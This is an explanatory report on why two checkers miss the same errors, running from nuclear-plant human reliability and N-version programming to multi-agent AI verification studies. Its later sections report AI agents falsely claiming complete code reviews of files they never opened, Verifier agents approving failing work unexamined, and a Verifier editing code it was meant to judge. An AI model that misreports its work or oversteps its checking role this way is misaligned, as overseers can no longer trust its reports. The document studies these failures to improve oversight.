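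### The chance that both judges miss

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for two language models that judge the same claims. The same arithmetic applies to two pilots looking at the same switches. One judge misses a share p₁ of the items that are wrong, and the other misses a share p₂ of them.

To work out how often both miss, give each judge a score of 1 for every wrong item missed and 0 for every one caught. The two scores multiply to 1 only when both judges miss, so the average of that product is the joint miss rate. For independent judges it equals p₁p₂. Statisticians call any difference from p₁p₂ the covariance. They divide it by the standard deviations of the two scores, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), to get the correlation, r. Solving for the joint miss rate gives:

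joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because any item both judges miss is one the better judge misses. When the two are equal, the weaker judge repeats all of the better judge's mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues define coverage as the share of the better judge's errors that the weaker judge exposes by disagreeing, which equals 1 − (joint miss rate / min(p₁, p₂)).

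Suppose one judge misses 10 per cent of errors and the other misses 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 wrong items, the better judge misses 50. If the judges are independent, the weaker one catches 45 of those 50, so both miss only 5 items (0.5 per cent) and coverage is 90 per cent. If r is 0.3, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 2.5 per cent. About 25 of the 1,000 items then get past both judges, and coverage falls to about 51 per cent. A correlation of 0.3 is close to the average of about 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between the answers of pairs of language models.

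When the two error rates differ, r cannot reach 1, because the weaker judge makes some mistakes that the better judge doesn't. With rates of 10 and 5 per cent, the maximum r is about 0.69. At that maximum, coverage is zero when the weaker judge checks second, because it catches none of the better judge's errors, even though a correlation of 0.69 may seem to leave it some use.

Errors can also be negatively correlated, so that each judge tends to catch what the other misses. This can help much less than a positive correlation can hurt. In the example, judges who never missed the same item would do only 0.5 percentage points better than independent judges, while judges whose misses overlapped as much as possible would do 4.5 points worse.

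### Why correlation matters most for accurate judges

The table shows what a correlation of 0.3 does to two judges who have the same error rate.

| Each judge misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss if r = 0.3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 31 times |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 301 times |

The accurate judges still miss fewer errors in total, but anyone who assumes that their errors are independent will misjudge that total by a much larger factor. People are also most likely to rely on a pair of judges without further checks when both are accurate.

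If two judges have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation r, the chance that one misses an item the other has missed is p + r(1 − p), which is close to r when p is very small. With a correlation of 0.3, the second of two nearly perfect judges will therefore miss about 30 per cent of the first one's errors, giving a coverage of about 70 per cent. If better training halves both error rates, roughly half as many errors will get past both judges, but coverage will stay at about 70 per cent.

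Choosing a checker who thinks differently can reduce r, but it may not help if that checker is less accurate. Suppose a doer errs 1 per cent of the time. A checker with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.3 would leave 0.31 per cent of items wrong. A checker with a correlation of 0.1 but an error rate of 10 per cent would leave 0.40 per cent wrong.

### Five levels of dependence

Engineers who estimate the risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant need to know how often one worker's error will get past another, but they rarely have the data to calculate r. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) instead have the analyst choose one of five levels of dependence between two tasks, such as doing a job and checking it. The 1980 text is a draft of the handbook from which Degani and Wiener took their estimates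 for checking items off a list.

At each level, Swain and Guttmann start with the error rate the checker would have if the doer's error made no difference. They then raise it towards 100 per cent, closing about 5 per cent of the gap for low dependence, 15 per cent for moderate and 50 per cent for high. If the two people have the same error rate, this is equivalent to setting r at about 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5. The table assumes that each would err on 1 per cent of tasks.

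| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses the doer's error | Errors that get past both, per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 |
| Low | 6% | 6 |
| Moderate | 15% | 15 |
| High | 50% | 50 |
| Complete | 100% | 100 |

Even low dependence makes the joint error six times as common as it would be with no dependence. Swain and Guttmann chose the three middle levels by judgement rather than measurement, aiming for believable answers. They had first spaced the levels at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the distance between no dependence and complete dependence, but dropped that spacing because the jump from no dependence to low dependence was much too large. The levels are therefore useful for testing how sensitive a system is to shared errors, but they are weak evidence of how often any particular pair will share one.

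The handbook advises analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close in time and place, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities. Two pilots running a checklist differ in rank, but they usually have similar training and look at the same panel at the same time. When one person does the work and another reads the instructions and checks, Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence, under which the checker misses half of the doer's errors. This roughly matches the cockpit audits, in which crews caught between a third and two-thirds of the errors that observers recorded.

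The three successive failures that Berman saw with a Boeing 737's pressurisation switch would also be less surprising if there were high dependence between the steps. With a 1 per cent error rate at each step and high dependence between successive steps, all three failures would occur together about once in 400 times, compared with once in a million if they were independent.

### Changing how the second person checks

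Swain and Guttmann use the example of a man preparing his own tax return to show how the method of checking affects dependence. If he checks a column by adding it from top to bottom again, he will probably repeat any mistake, so they assume high dependence. If he adds from bottom to top, they assume low dependence rather than zero, because he may have written a 3 that looks like an 8 and may misread it both times. By the next day he will have forgotten the sums, and a fresh calculation should be essentially independent of the first. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he is likely to misunderstand it again the next day.

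A different person would not necessarily do better. If a taxpayer gives an accounting firm a believable but incorrect record of his expenses, the firm's calculation will contain the same error, however good its accountants are. Swain and Guttmann treat this as complete dependence.

Suppose a nurse misreads a prescription for 1.5 millilitres as 15, fills a syringe and asks a colleague, "Fifteen millilitres, is that right?" If the colleague only compares the syringe with the number she has just heard, the two will match. To catch the error, she has to read the prescription and work out the dose herself, preferably before she hears the first nurse's figure. The crew that calculated flaps 5 but set flaps 1 needed the same kind of check, because their spoken answer matched the lever.

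This kind of separation can help in software too. In an experiment in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), an AI verifier that started without the builder's conversation found more planted faults than the builder's own tests did.

The five levels have been in use for decades, but later researchers have found problems with them. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, point out that probability theory does not always permit complete dependence. If the doer errs on 10 per cent of tasks and the checker would err on only 5 per cent, the checker cannot miss more than half of the doer's errors. In a newer method from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the analyst identifies how one failure changes the circumstances of the next action and then recalculates the chance of error in those circumstances, rather than starting by choosing a level.

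### Programs that fail together

Error correlation is hard to measure in people because two pilots can't perform a million identical checks, but researchers can run computer programs that many times. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several programmers separately write programs for the same task, and a computer compares the results. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected. This protects against an error in one program, but the comparison can't detect the error when both programs give the same wrong answer.

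Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. After each program had passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of another program that they had good reason to trust.

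Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others gave the right results on more than 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 if the failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

One pair reached the upper limit on shared error. A program from Virginia failed 323 times in the million tests and a program from California failed 936 times. If they had been independent, they would probably not have failed together even once. In fact, the Californian program failed on all 323 of the tests that defeated the Virginian one. The correlation between their failures was about 0.59, the highest possible for those two rates, and coverage was zero. (Knight and Leveson counted any wrong result among 241 as a failure, so two programs that failed the same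 test did not necessarily give the same wrong answer. A comparison might have revealed some of these failures.)

Most pairs did much better. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million tests. A pair with one program from each university failed together about 11 times, compared with about 0.4 times if their failures had been independent. The second program therefore eliminated more than 98 per cent of the failures, but left about 30 times as many as independence would predict. Knight and Leveson warned that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but did not conclude that it is useless. They recommended waiting for more evidence before using it where a failure could endanger lives.

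Several programmers made similar mistakes without copying each other, because they found the same parts of the problem difficult. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Even the student who had done the most professional work on similar systems wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

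Two judges' misses can be highly correlated even if the judges never communicate, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose 2 per cent of errors are hard to spot, and each judge has an independent 50 per cent chance of missing each of those but never misses an easy one. Each judge then misses 1 per cent of all errors. Both miss a quarter of the hard ones, or 0.5 per cent of the total. That is 50 times the rate we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates, and about the rate that Swain and Guttmann's high-dependence level would give. Keeping the judges apart wouldn't reduce this rate; one of them would need a method that makes the hard errors easier to spot.

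Knight and Leveson suggest another reason for shared faults. Ordinary testing may remove unusual faults and leave those that come from common misunderstandings. If so, errors missed in one round of checking are more likely than average to be missed in another.

The experiment used one problem, student programmers and programs of up to about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson say that its results may not extend to other programs. The question has since become more relevant. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have greatly reduced the cost of generating many versions of a program, which used to be a major obstacle, and that people have begun to experiment with doing so.

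### Two people and one automatic aid

Two people can also share an error because they trust the same source of information. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automatic aid instead of checking other evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes research with Kathleen Mosier and others that tested whether a second person protects against this bias.

Students did a simulated flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed buttons when particular events occurred. An automatic aid announced the events and recommended what to do. Skitka told the students that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

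In an experiment with students working alone, the aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. The aid still improved overall performance from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89. Students with the aid did better when it was right, but many had stopped watching for events it might miss.

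Skitka then compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students who worked alone. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Across all the groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number. The experiment later appeared in a journal as *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

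If a person working alone missed 1.85 of six events, or 31 per cent, two people whose errors were independent would both miss about 10 per cent, or 0.6 events. An improvement of that size should have been easy to detect with 96 crews. The partners' errors were therefore far from independent, or the co-pilots were watching much less carefully than a person working alone.

The co-pilots also had up to 75 multiplication problems to do, which gave them a good reason to watch less carefully. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed an event had to tell the pilot in time. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a busy partner than about a dedicated checker, but the pilot who reads a checklist in a modern cockpit usually has other work too.

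Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce their errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Teaching them about the specific mistakes people make with such aids did help. Participants with this training followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they did not notice more of the unannounced events.

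### Relying on a partner

Skitka considered two ways a partner might affect effort. Some research has found that people work harder around others, particularly on simple or familiar tasks. Other research has found social loafing, in which people try less hard in a group than alone. In a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three thought of 75 per cent as many uses for an object as they did alone. When the task was to notice brief flashes on a screen, the groups made more than twice as many errors.

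Loafing reduces the value of a second checker even if errors are uncorrelated, because it increases the individual miss rates, p₁ and p₂. Suppose one careful person working alone would miss 1 per cent of errors. If two people rely on each other and each misses 10 per cent as a result, 1 per cent of errors will still get past both when their misses are independent, so the second person adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.3, the benefit disappears once each person's miss rate reaches about 3 per cent.

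Swain and Guttmann doubt that being checked makes workers so careless that the team does worse than one person alone. They estimate that a checker in a nuclear plant who uses a written procedure misses about 10 per cent of errors, so the doer would have to make ten times as many mistakes to cancel out the benefit. Their argument is weaker for a two-person team in which one person reads and checks, because they estimate that this checker misses half of the errors. The doer would then only have to make twice as many mistakes. The flash-detection result suggests that such a doubling is possible, though it comes from a very different task.

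Checkers also become less careful when they trust the doer. Swain and Guttmann write that a checker who considers a colleague reliable may miss an error in plain view because he doesn't expect one, but may take extra care with a novice's work. In the industrial studies they reviewed, inspectors found between 30 and 90 per cent of defects, with the lower rates where defects were rare, at 1 per cent or less. It is therefore risky to assume that a checker tested on work with many errors will catch the same share of a careful colleague's few mistakes.

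Adding more checkers may give each less reason to look. In one experiment with electronics inspectors, the first inspection found 45 per cent of the defects and the next two each found about 15 per cent more. By the sixth, inspections were finding almost nothing new. Those inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge. Swain and Guttmann expect checkers in a power plant to be less motivated, and a third or fourth checker there may regard the job as make-work. They advise analysts to give no credit for more than two checkers on a routine task.

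## Splitting reading, doing and approving between AI agents

An airline can tell a monitoring pilot to look at the flap gauge before accepting an answer, but it can't stop the pilot from accepting one out of habit. Developers who divide a task between AI agents have more control. They can decide which files each agent may open or change, and whether it sees the other agents' messages. They can also record everything each agent looked at.

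*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of division on a large set of tasks, most of them bugs from real open-source software. Three agents share each task. The Planner reads the full requirements but can't touch the program's files. The Executor edits the files and runs commands, but gets only a short brief and whatever the Planner sends. The Verifier reads the full requirements and decides whether the work passes. Each agent runs in its own container, a walled-off part of the computer, so the operating system enforces the roles.

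### The cockpit procedure, part by part

| Part of the check | In the cockpit | In TeamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the requirements | Both pilots | Planner and Verifier |
| Who does the work | Either pilot, during the flow | Executor |
| Who names each item to check | The pilot reading the card | Nobody; the Verifier works it out from the requirements |
| Who approves | The pilot who answers, and ideally the reader too | Verifier |
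| What the approver can inspect | Levers, gauges and lights | The Executor's files and test logs |

The clearest difference between pilots and checker agents is that pilots check one item at a time, whereas a checker agent usually receives the finished job all at once and returns a single verdict. The agent has to decide what to check, and its approval looks the same whether it checked everything or forgot half. In the online shop, the checker might confirm that the payment page no longer resends its request but not check whether customers who deliberately order the same thing twice are still charged for both orders.

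Developers can bring the two closer together by writing the items down. Sion and April propose a "Verification Contract", which a person approves before any code exists. The contract lists specific claims for each requirement that a test could disprove, such as that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction, and the evidence needed to support them. The checker then reports on each requirement separately and lists anything it could not verify. Their experiment did not test the contract.

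A pilot checking the flaps can also read a gauge that shows where they are, whatever the other pilot believes. In contrast, TeamBench's Verifier can read the code but can't run it, so every test result it sees comes from the agent it is checking. More generally, a check isn't independent if the agent doing the work can alter the monitor.

Both pilots also know the correct setting, whereas the Executor depends on the Planner to pass the requirements on. In a sample of 792 runs, the Planner's messages contained on average 79 per cent of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24 per cent appeared in the Executor's commands and their results. The Executor may have followed some requirements without repeating their wording, so the real loss was probably smaller.

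### How often the Verifier approved failing work

To measure the Verifier's judgement, Kim and colleagues tried every way of assigning three small commercial models to the three roles. They ran each of the 27 combinations three times on each of 25 tasks, for a total of 2,025 runs. A script graded the work and passed it only if it met every check.

The Verifier gave a verdict in 1,083 of the runs. It approved 384 of the 778 submissions that failed the grader, a false-accept rate of 49.4 per cent, but rejected only 20 of the 305 that passed. The false-accept rate was 36 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

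The other 942 runs produced no valid verdict, for reasons that included timeouts and software errors. Kim and colleagues' more cautious calculation counts all of these as failing submissions that the Verifier did not approve, which lowers the false-accept rate to 22.3 per cent. This figure is a better estimate of how often bad work would get through a system that treats a missing verdict as a rejection, while the 49.4 per cent figure is better for judging how far to trust an approval process that reaches a verdict. The lower figure assumes that none of the 942 submissions would have passed the grader, so the true rate may be slightly higher.

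Some of the false accepts may be the grader's mistakes. Kim and colleagues audited the 90 tasks they use to rank models, partly by looking for a solution that the grader would accept, and 57 passed. On the audited tasks, the false-accept rate was 38.7 per cent. Three language models also judged 285 runs without seeing the grader's result, but they barely agreed with one another, so their judgments did not help validate the grader. The grader is also strict, failing any work that misses one check out of ten. Even so, a Verifier that approves more than a third of failing work on the audited tasks is a weak safeguard.

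Many of the false accepts resemble lapses in the cockpit. In some, the Verifier approved the work without inspecting the Executor's evidence, as a pilot might answer "down, three green" without looking. In others, it repeated the Executor's claim that the work was complete without comparing the work with the requirements, the same mistake the nurse's colleague makes when she compares the syringe with the number she has just heard.

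A checker can avoid repeating a claim by working out its own answer. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (Wilke, 2026) describes a system of agents that turns a photograph of a steel bracket into an analysis of its strength. The agent that reviews the computer model of the bracket makes its own count of the features in the photograph instead of checking the count that the modelling agent reported.

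### Roles set by permission or by prompt

Sometimes the Verifier tried to fix the work instead of judging it. Kim and colleagues compared their enforced roles with a version in which the agents shared tools and message history, and only their instructions defined their roles. The Verifier tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times with instructions alone and 72 times with enforced roles, over almost the same number of runs.

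The work passed about equally often with instructions alone (42.7 per cent of runs) and with enforced roles (40.5 per cent). Agents stepped outside their roles in about 6 per cent of turns in both versions, but the Executor did the Planner's job more often when the roles were enforced.

Wilke runs all the doer and reviewer agents on the same model and argues that separating their roles by prompt is enough to expose errors a single agent would miss. The similar pass rates in TeamBench don't contradict this, but Wilke demonstrates the system on only one bracket and doesn't compare it with a single-agent version. The case for enforcing roles is that without enforcement, an agent may approve work it partly wrote. If the Verifier rewrites the code and then approves it, nobody else has checked the rewritten part.

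### When a Verifier made the result worse

A checker that approves too much can be worse than having no checker. When Kim and colleagues ran 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the Verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. The score is the percentage of the grader's checks that the work meets.

The Verifier can lower the score by asking for changes to work that was better without them. In a task based on a bug in the web software Django, the Executor wrote a patch that would have improved the score. The Verifier asked for an extra safeguard, and the Executor went too far in adding it and broke a test that had been passing. The team scored 0.25 out of 1, compared with 0.33 without a Verifier. On another task, the Verifier rejected two attempts that would have broken a program written in several languages. The team scored 1, while a single agent with full access scored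 0.45.

The 5.5-point figure comes from one model, and results differed for others. On the 90 ranking tasks, removing the Verifier raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 27.8 to 34.4 per cent but lowered the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.7, the best performer, from 37.8 to 33.3 per cent. TeamBench therefore doesn't show that a Verifier generally worsens results.

Teams did no better than single agents on average. The difference across the 155 tasks was 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. But on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, the team did 15.7 points better, and on the next fifth it did 8.8 points better. On the remaining tasks, the team did between 6.8 and 10.1 points worse. Kim and colleagues conclude that a team improves results when a single agent is struggling and worsens them when the single agent is already doing well.

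Part of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. A task can end up in the lowest group because the single agent had an unlucky run, and any second attempt would then tend to score higher. Tasks on which the single agent was lucky would tend to score lower the second time. To measure how much of the pattern comes from using teams, one could run the single agent several times on each task, using some runs to group the tasks and others to compare scores.

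### People in the same roles

Kim and colleagues also ran a small study in which 18 people did TeamBench tasks in 40 sessions. Some worked alone, some in teams of three, and some as the Verifier for an AI Planner and an AI Executor.

People checking AI work took a median of three minutes and two recorded actions per session. They approved the work in 16 of 17 sessions, but the grader passed only four of the 17 submissions. The human teams took a median of 26 minutes and 39 actions, but their Verifiers approved all 11 submissions and the grader passed none.

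These results probably make the human Verifiers look worse than they were. Kim and colleagues could not fully reproduce one of the grader's tests for the human sessions, so some of the failed submissions may have been correct. Much of the work was also nearly right. On average, the submissions met 79 per cent of the grader's checks when people worked with AI and 60 per cent in the human teams.

Members of the human teams still rated the value of the Verifier's role highly, at 3.75 out of 5. They named missed verification as a main reason for problems in only four of 32 questionnaires. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the high false-accept rate of the AI Verifiers. But people who had just missed faults in work they approved would be unlikely to blame their own checking, and the grader's results suggest that the human Verifiers had much the same weakness as the AI ones.

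### Reviews of files that nobody opened

Approving without inspection is easier to prove with agents than with pilots, because software can record every file an agent opens. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used these records to show for the first time that coding agents often skip files they were asked to review.

They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. All the files for each job fitted within the amount of text the model could handle at once. An agent got credit for a file if it saw a single line that appeared in no other file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs.

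The final report was misleading in 80.4 per cent of those incomplete reviews. In 52.8 per cent, the report explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the gap. The misleading share ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models were no more honest about the gaps.

Smyth and colleagues had planted faults in the files, so they could measure how much the skipping affected detection. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the faults, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that opened every file. Agents reported a fault 83.2 per cent of the time when they had read all the lines needed to recognise it, and 1.8 per cent of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more faults, 76.8 per cent, but they had at least warned the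 reader.

These rates are probably higher than for ordinary reviews. Smyth and colleagues spread the evidence across many files so that the jobs required thorough reading, because simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behaviour. But long reviews of many connected files are also the ones people are most tempted to hand to an agent.

*Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) found the same problem in an agent that searches code for security flaws. In 10 of 47 audits, the agent listed files as analysed that it had neither opened nor searched. In one report, it claimed to have covered all 34 files when it had left a whole group of them unread. The flaws it reported did come from code it had inspected, but its claim that the other files were clear was false, and an approval relies on that claim.

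When Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to delegate parts of the review to other agents, it covered all the files more often. Delegation did not improve the reporting, however. When a review was still incomplete, the main agent hid the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

Developers can catch unopened files by comparing an agent's report with the record of files it opened. Airlines have no equivalent outside eye-tracking research. An agent can still open a file and read little of it. In 17.8 per cent of the runs in which agents opened every file, they covered less than half of the text.

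An agent can also see the evidence and fail to use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended. In 41 of those 68 runs, an agent had received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, a verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

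In 44 of the runs, an agent verified something incorrectly, and the evidence it should have checked varied. Sometimes it needed to trace an invented fact to its source, and sometimes to compare the task with the user's original request. In six of these runs, the task had been garbled between agents, so an agent that checked the work perfectly against the garbled version would still have approved the wrong thing. A language model classified the runs and no person has verified the results, so the exact counts are uncertain. All the runs had failed, so they can't show how often teams of agents do use such evidence.

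### How the same model can still be a useful checker

The strongest evidence for checker agents comes from *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which used the same model as doer and checker. The model attempted each task ten times, and the researchers then set up a procedure for checking the results. The tasks came from five collections of office and programming work, such as writing reports and completing spreadsheets.

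The checker does two jobs in separate contexts, where a context is the text a model is given when it answers. In one, it looks for points where the ten attempts disagree and uses the source files to settle them. In the other, it looks for errors in what all the attempts share. In a third context, a model receives both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and revises it.

Suppose the task is to find a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts give 100 million dollars, from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million dollars, from the final report. A majority vote would choose 100 million. The checker looks up the version history and finds that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is right. It also checks the currency, which all three attempts gave as dollars, and finds that the figure should be in euros.

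The table shows how many points each kind of checking added to the average score of a single attempt.

| What the checker did | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ten attempts and picked one | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Also had the source files and tools | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Followed the full procedure, picking only | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Followed the full procedure and revised the result | 6.2 | 6.4 |

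Judging the attempts only by reading them added almost nothing. About half of the gain from picking came from access to the source files and tools, and the rest came from the procedure and its written advice on what to check. Even the full procedure fell far short of always picking the best of the ten attempts, which would have gained 15.5 points with Gemini and 13.5 with Claude.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can catch its own errors partly because ten attempts reveal alternatives that are missing from a single attempt. They also suggest that the checker has a narrower task than the doer, because it can concentrate on one claim at a time and look up the evidence for it. Keeping the two checking jobs in separate contexts added 0.8 points with both models.

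The written advice works much like a checklist, with 18 short guides on how to read and check particular kinds of document and how those documents tend to go wrong. Removing the guides lowered scores by 2.1 points with Gemini and 2.3 with Claude. Zhang and colleagues also had Claude write its own guides after seeing where earlier checks had failed, and these worked better on new tasks than the ones people had written. Under one of Claude's guides, the checker reads the years in the label of a growth rate and confirms that the formula uses the same years.

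The procedure helped much less with errors that all ten attempts shared. On one collection of banking, law and consulting tasks, Claude's ten attempts were wrong on 34 per cent of the points on which they all agreed. Picking an attempt gained 6.1 points on tasks where the attempts disagreed, but only 0.6 where they gave the same answer. When the checker examined a shared error and left it uncorrected, it had usually confirmed a correct intermediate result, stopped checking where the doer had, and missed the mistake in a later step.

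These gains are compatible with the high false-accept rates in TeamBench. Zhang and colleagues measured whether checking improved the final work, not whether the checker could tell good work from bad. A checker could reliably pick the best of ten poor reports and still wrongly approve it. Their checker also had much better working conditions than TeamBench's Verifier, which saw one submission and could not run any commands. The comparison with a single attempt leaves out the extra computation needed to produce the other nine.

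### What a checker inherits from the doer

A checker can share the doer's mistakes because it runs on the same model or because it has read the doer's work. Developers can reduce the second risk by starting the checker in a fresh context, without the conversation in which the doer made its decisions.

Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The same model then reviewed them under different conditions. Song scored the reviews using F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were planted errors. The model scored 28.6 per cent when given only the finished piece, and 21.7 per cent when it did a second review in the original conversation with the first review still visible.

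Song first reported that a fresh review also beat a single review in the original conversation, but withdrew this claim in a second version of the paper. The single review scored 27.1 per cent once Song excluded a run whose records could not be verified, and the remaining difference could be chance. A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), notes that none of these reviews' records include the model's original output. The experiment therefore gives some support for taking a second look in a fresh context, but little evidence on whether a fresh context improves the first look. Even the fresh reviewers found only 27 per cent of the planted errors.

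Sion and April provide stronger evidence. They had a coding agent build three small services, such as a room-booking system, and write its own tests. The agent's own tests detected 85.1 per cent of 46 planted faults on average, and tests written by the same model in a fresh context detected 95.4 per cent.

The builder's finished programs were all correct, so it had understood the requirements, but its tests were incomplete because it tested only what it had thought of. In one service, a payment request carries a key so that the system can recognise a retry, and the key must belong to the user rather than to a single login session. The builder programmed this correctly but never tested it. If a later change had broken it, the tests would still have passed, and a checker that relied on them would have missed the error.

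A checker that reads the builder's code can also adopt the builder's interpretation of the specification. Sion and April deliberately left some points unclear in one specification, such as whether a key could be empty. When the model read the specification before the code, it produced questions about two of these points in at least three of five runs. It never produced questions about them when it had the code from the start, perhaps because the code had already settled them.

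Reading the code still helps. Checkers that had the code from the start detected 93.7 per cent of the planted faults, compared with 90.6 per cent for those that used only the specification. The best result came from writing tests from the specification first, locking them, and then reading the code to add more.

The independent tests also raised false alarms. At first they would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, mostly because the researchers' software could not run some of the tests. After the researchers fixed this, the tests would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs. The builder produced no faulty programs, so the experiment can't show how many real faults the tests would have stopped.

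Sion and April think a checker should demonstrate a fault but leave the repair to the builder, because a checker that makes repairs becomes a second builder. In VeriHarness, by contrast, about two points of the total gain came from letting the checker revise the work. The revisions improved the average score with both models, but the same context that revised the work also delivered it. Only the benchmark's grader checked the revised version independently, and an ordinary user would not have that grader.

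## Whether a different model catches what the first one missed

In the VeriHarness experiment, a model checking its own work corrected few of the errors that appeared in all ten of its attempts. A developer might therefore use another company's model as the checker, hoping that it makes different mistakes. This should help if the original checker shared the doer's misunderstandings. If the original was just poor at checking, the developer needs a better checker, whether from the same company or another.

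### Testing for a shared blind spot

A high false-accept rate doesn't show which of these problems a checker has. In TeamBench, Gemini 3 Flash approved 77 per cent of failing submissions, but that figure combines work by three different models, so Gemini may just have been lenient. Better evidence of a shared blind spot would be a checker that misses more of its own family's errors than of equally hard errors by other models. (A family is a group of related models, usually from one developer and in several sizes.)

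Suppose models A and B each do a set of tasks, and each then checks both sets. Checker A approves 40 per cent of A's failing work and 25 per cent of B's. A might have a blind spot for its own mistakes, or its mistakes might be subtler than B's. Checker B's results can distinguish between these explanations, because B checked the same work.

| False-accept rate | Errors made by A | Errors made by B |
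|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 40% | 25% |
| Checker B, if A's errors are just harder to spot | 40% | 25% |
| Checker B, if each model misses its own kind of error | 25% | 40% |

Differences in how hard mistakes are to spot are a problem for such tests. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judge models assess code that 35 versions of a coding agent had written to fix the same 250 software faults. The judges accepted more of the failed fixes from more capable agents, even when Li compared agents on the same faults, presumably because a capable agent's failed fix is closer to a correct one. A judge from a strong model family could therefore seem to favour other models in that family when their mistakes are only harder to spot.

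*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the test in the table. In the study, 37 language models solved problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, then judged their own and one another's answers. Among the 21 models that had been further trained as useful assistants, better solvers accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. This fits a blind spot shared within a family, because leniency alone would have raised both shares.

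The comparison doesn't fully control for difficulty. A strong model's own errors are all on problems hard enough for a strong model to get wrong, while many of the errors it judges from other families come from weaker models, which also fail on easier problems. The figures for relatives have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since strong models tend to have strong relatives. Ruling this out would require comparing two equally good checkers, one related to the doer and one not, on the same wrong answers.

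Lu and colleagues also found that a checker accepted more of the solver's wrong answers when the two models' written solutions were more similar, even if the models came from different families. Model family is therefore only a rough guide to whether a checker will be independent.

Some models also check their work without being asked. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96 per cent of their solutions, and DeepSeek models in 73 per cent, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for two older families. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is why Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained so little from checking their own answers separately. The same model had already missed any errors left in those answers when it first checked them.

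Checking helped most with mathematics and logic, and least with factual recall. A checker can test a finished sudoku against the rules without solving it again, but to reject a false statement about chemistry it needs much the same knowledge as the solver. If both models learned the same falsehood, a different way of checking won't help unless the checker can look the fact up.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

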